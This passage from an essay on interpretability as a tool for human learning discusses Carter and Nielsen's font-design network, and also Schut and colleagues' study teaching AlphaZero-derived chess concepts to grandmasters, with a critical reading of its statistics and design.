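Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, wanted people to use what a network had learned in their own thinking. They built on intelligence augmentation, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 idea that computers could support people's own problem solving. They contrasted this with "cognitive outsourcing", where a person asks a machine for an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go, and learns nothing else. They hoped that networks could help produce more inventions that change how people think, as words, maps and algebra did.

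Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A picture of one letter at 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 brightness values. Their network could produce such a picture from just 40 numbers, after training on more than 50,000 fonts. Changing the 40 numbers changes the font. To make a font bolder, the tool uses

bolding vector = average of the numbers for bold fonts − average of the numbers for other fonts

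Suppose each font were described by two numbers instead of 40, and the averages were (0.9, 0.2) for bold fonts and (0.3, 0.4) for the others. The bolding vector would be the difference, (0.6, −0.2). Adding half of it to a font at (0.1, 0.7) gives (0.4, 0.6), and the network draws the letters for that point.

When the font tool makes a capital A bolder, it moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, so the small triangle at the top stays open and the letter remains legible. A crude program that added pixels around every edge would soon fill in the triangle. The network learned the tool's rule from the fonts without anyone programming it, and a person can learn the rule by playing with the tool.

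But professional designers already followed the rule, so the example shows people learning from a network what experts already knew. Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that the rule is only implicit in the tool, and the user has to notice it. She may also infer false rules. Many of the generated fonts lack the tail on the capital Q, and strong bolding makes serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, start to disappear. A beginner might conclude that bold letters shouldn't have serifs.

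Carter and Nielsen hoped for more from later models. They compared a good network to a scientific theory, which reduces a vast number of variables to a few and sometimes predicts something new. Physicists describe a gas of about 10²³ molecules by its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities, and in 1924 they used such a description to predict a new phase of matter. Carter and Nielsen wondered whether people could discover cubism by exploring a model trained only on earlier paintings, though they thought this was beyond the models of 2017.

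Bret Victor, an interface designer whose talk on "unthinkable" thoughts Olah had quoted in 2015, read a draft and told Carter and Nielsen that he was opposed, in an email headed *Re: using AI to augment human intelligence* (2017). He objected, among other things, to their claim that artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation had competed for money and talented people, because he couldn't think of an example. They thanked him for his feedback but kept the claim.

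### When the network is only the instrument

One of Carter and Nielsen's examples shows how this purpose differs from the others. In some networks that generate faces, adding a "smile vector" also makes the face look more feminine, because more of the women in the training pictures were smiling. An auditor would record this as a fault, and a user who only wanted a smiling portrait would get a misleading result. But a sociologist studying how people pose for photographs might find it the most interesting thing in the network.

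A zoologist studying dogs through a classifier can tolerate a less accurate interface than an auditor can. If a display wrongly indicates that the classifier relies on the fur around a dog's eyes, the auditor has a false belief about the system she is responsible for. The zoologist can check the dogs themselves. If the fur does differ between breeds, she has learned something even though the display misrepresented the network. If it doesn't, she has lost only some time. She would have to check the dogs even if the display were faithful, because the classifier may rely on a difference that exists only in the photographs.

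By 2019 the metaphor for learning about the world by looking inside a network had changed from a telescope to a microscope. Olah ranked this use of interpretability last because he doubted it could compete with AI agents. Carter and Nielsen had already partly answered that doubt. They thought machines might eventually surpass people at most mental tasks, but that learning to think in new ways would still be worthwhile, just as people enjoy getting better at chess although machines play it better. That is a good reason to want tools that help people do this, but a company could still choose an agent instead.

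### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a convenient test of whether people can learn from a network's internals, because programs play it better than any person and there are centuries of human knowledge to compare against. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues still found many familiar human concepts in its representations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

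AlphaZero uses a network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search to follow many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it considered worse. They then looked for a list of weights v that told them apart by the score

v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

where the z's are the activations of one layer. The score had to be higher at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse ones, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. Among the lists that met this condition, the program chose the one with the smallest weights in total, which tends to leave most of them at zero. Such a list is a candidate concept, a guess at what AlphaZero was aiming for. It has no name, and the method doesn't produce a description.

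Schut and colleagues used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, one slightly stronger than the other, so that the concepts would be ones it learned late. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Another program had to be able to learn the concept.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's positions. It studied some of these positions, and the researchers tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
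- **The concept had to be new.** The researchers tried to rebuild each list of weights from patterns of activation typical of AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns typical of human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, so they had only examples to learn from, as the 2018 article had proposed for ideas without names.

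| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be chance, but that error looks too small. With each concept treated as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is then still probably real, but much less certain.

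### What the players learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square, where it helps to control the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where a black pawn could attack it, and then withdrew it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the defenses around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count of nine points for six. White stands better after the trade because the pawn was lured forward, and would otherwise be losing.

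The grandmaster who received this puzzle solved none of the four puzzles for its concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards. Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. It begins with a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned a concept that no one could describe. They speculate that AlphaZero generally gives less weight than people do to the value of its pieces and switches more easily between the two sides of the board.

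This result fits the 2018 claim about examples fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that looking inside AlphaZero was necessary. The researchers used its activations to choose and group the puzzles, but the grandmasters studied its moves, which are outputs. Players had long been learning from AlphaZero's published games without looking inside it. To find out what the internals added, researchers would have to give some grandmasters randomly chosen AlphaZero positions and see whether they improved as much.

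Schut and colleagues also trained the student program on random positions, and it learned much less from them. They made no such comparison for the human players, who all went through the same three stages. Some of the players' gain could therefore come from easier puzzles in the last stage or from a general lesson, such as looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players of this strength already look for strange moves. They call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them.

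### From chess to science

Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. That standard is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero plays far better than any person, but in science nobody can assume that the model is right. They didn't test whether the players went on to win more games. They chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether a concept is useful there than in science or medicine, and they didn't try their method on any other system.

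A scientific discovery of this kind would have to meet two conditions that the chess study didn't. The first is that the idea came from the model's internals. If a network predicts that a certain molecule will kill bacteria and a laboratory confirms it, the prediction is useful, but people have learned about only one molecule and may still not know why it works. They would learn more if they looked inside the network and found a feature that many effective molecules share and that chemists hadn't noticed.

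The second condition is a check that doesn't depend on the model or its training data. Suppose the zoologist suspects, from the pictures of GoogLeNet's detectors, that huskies have a differently shaped patch of fur above the eyes. Testing this on more photographs from the same collection would be a poor check, because they may have the same bias as the ones used to train the network. It would be better to find dogs whose breed is confirmed by their pedigree, measure the patch without knowing each dog's breed, and then see whether the two breeds differ.
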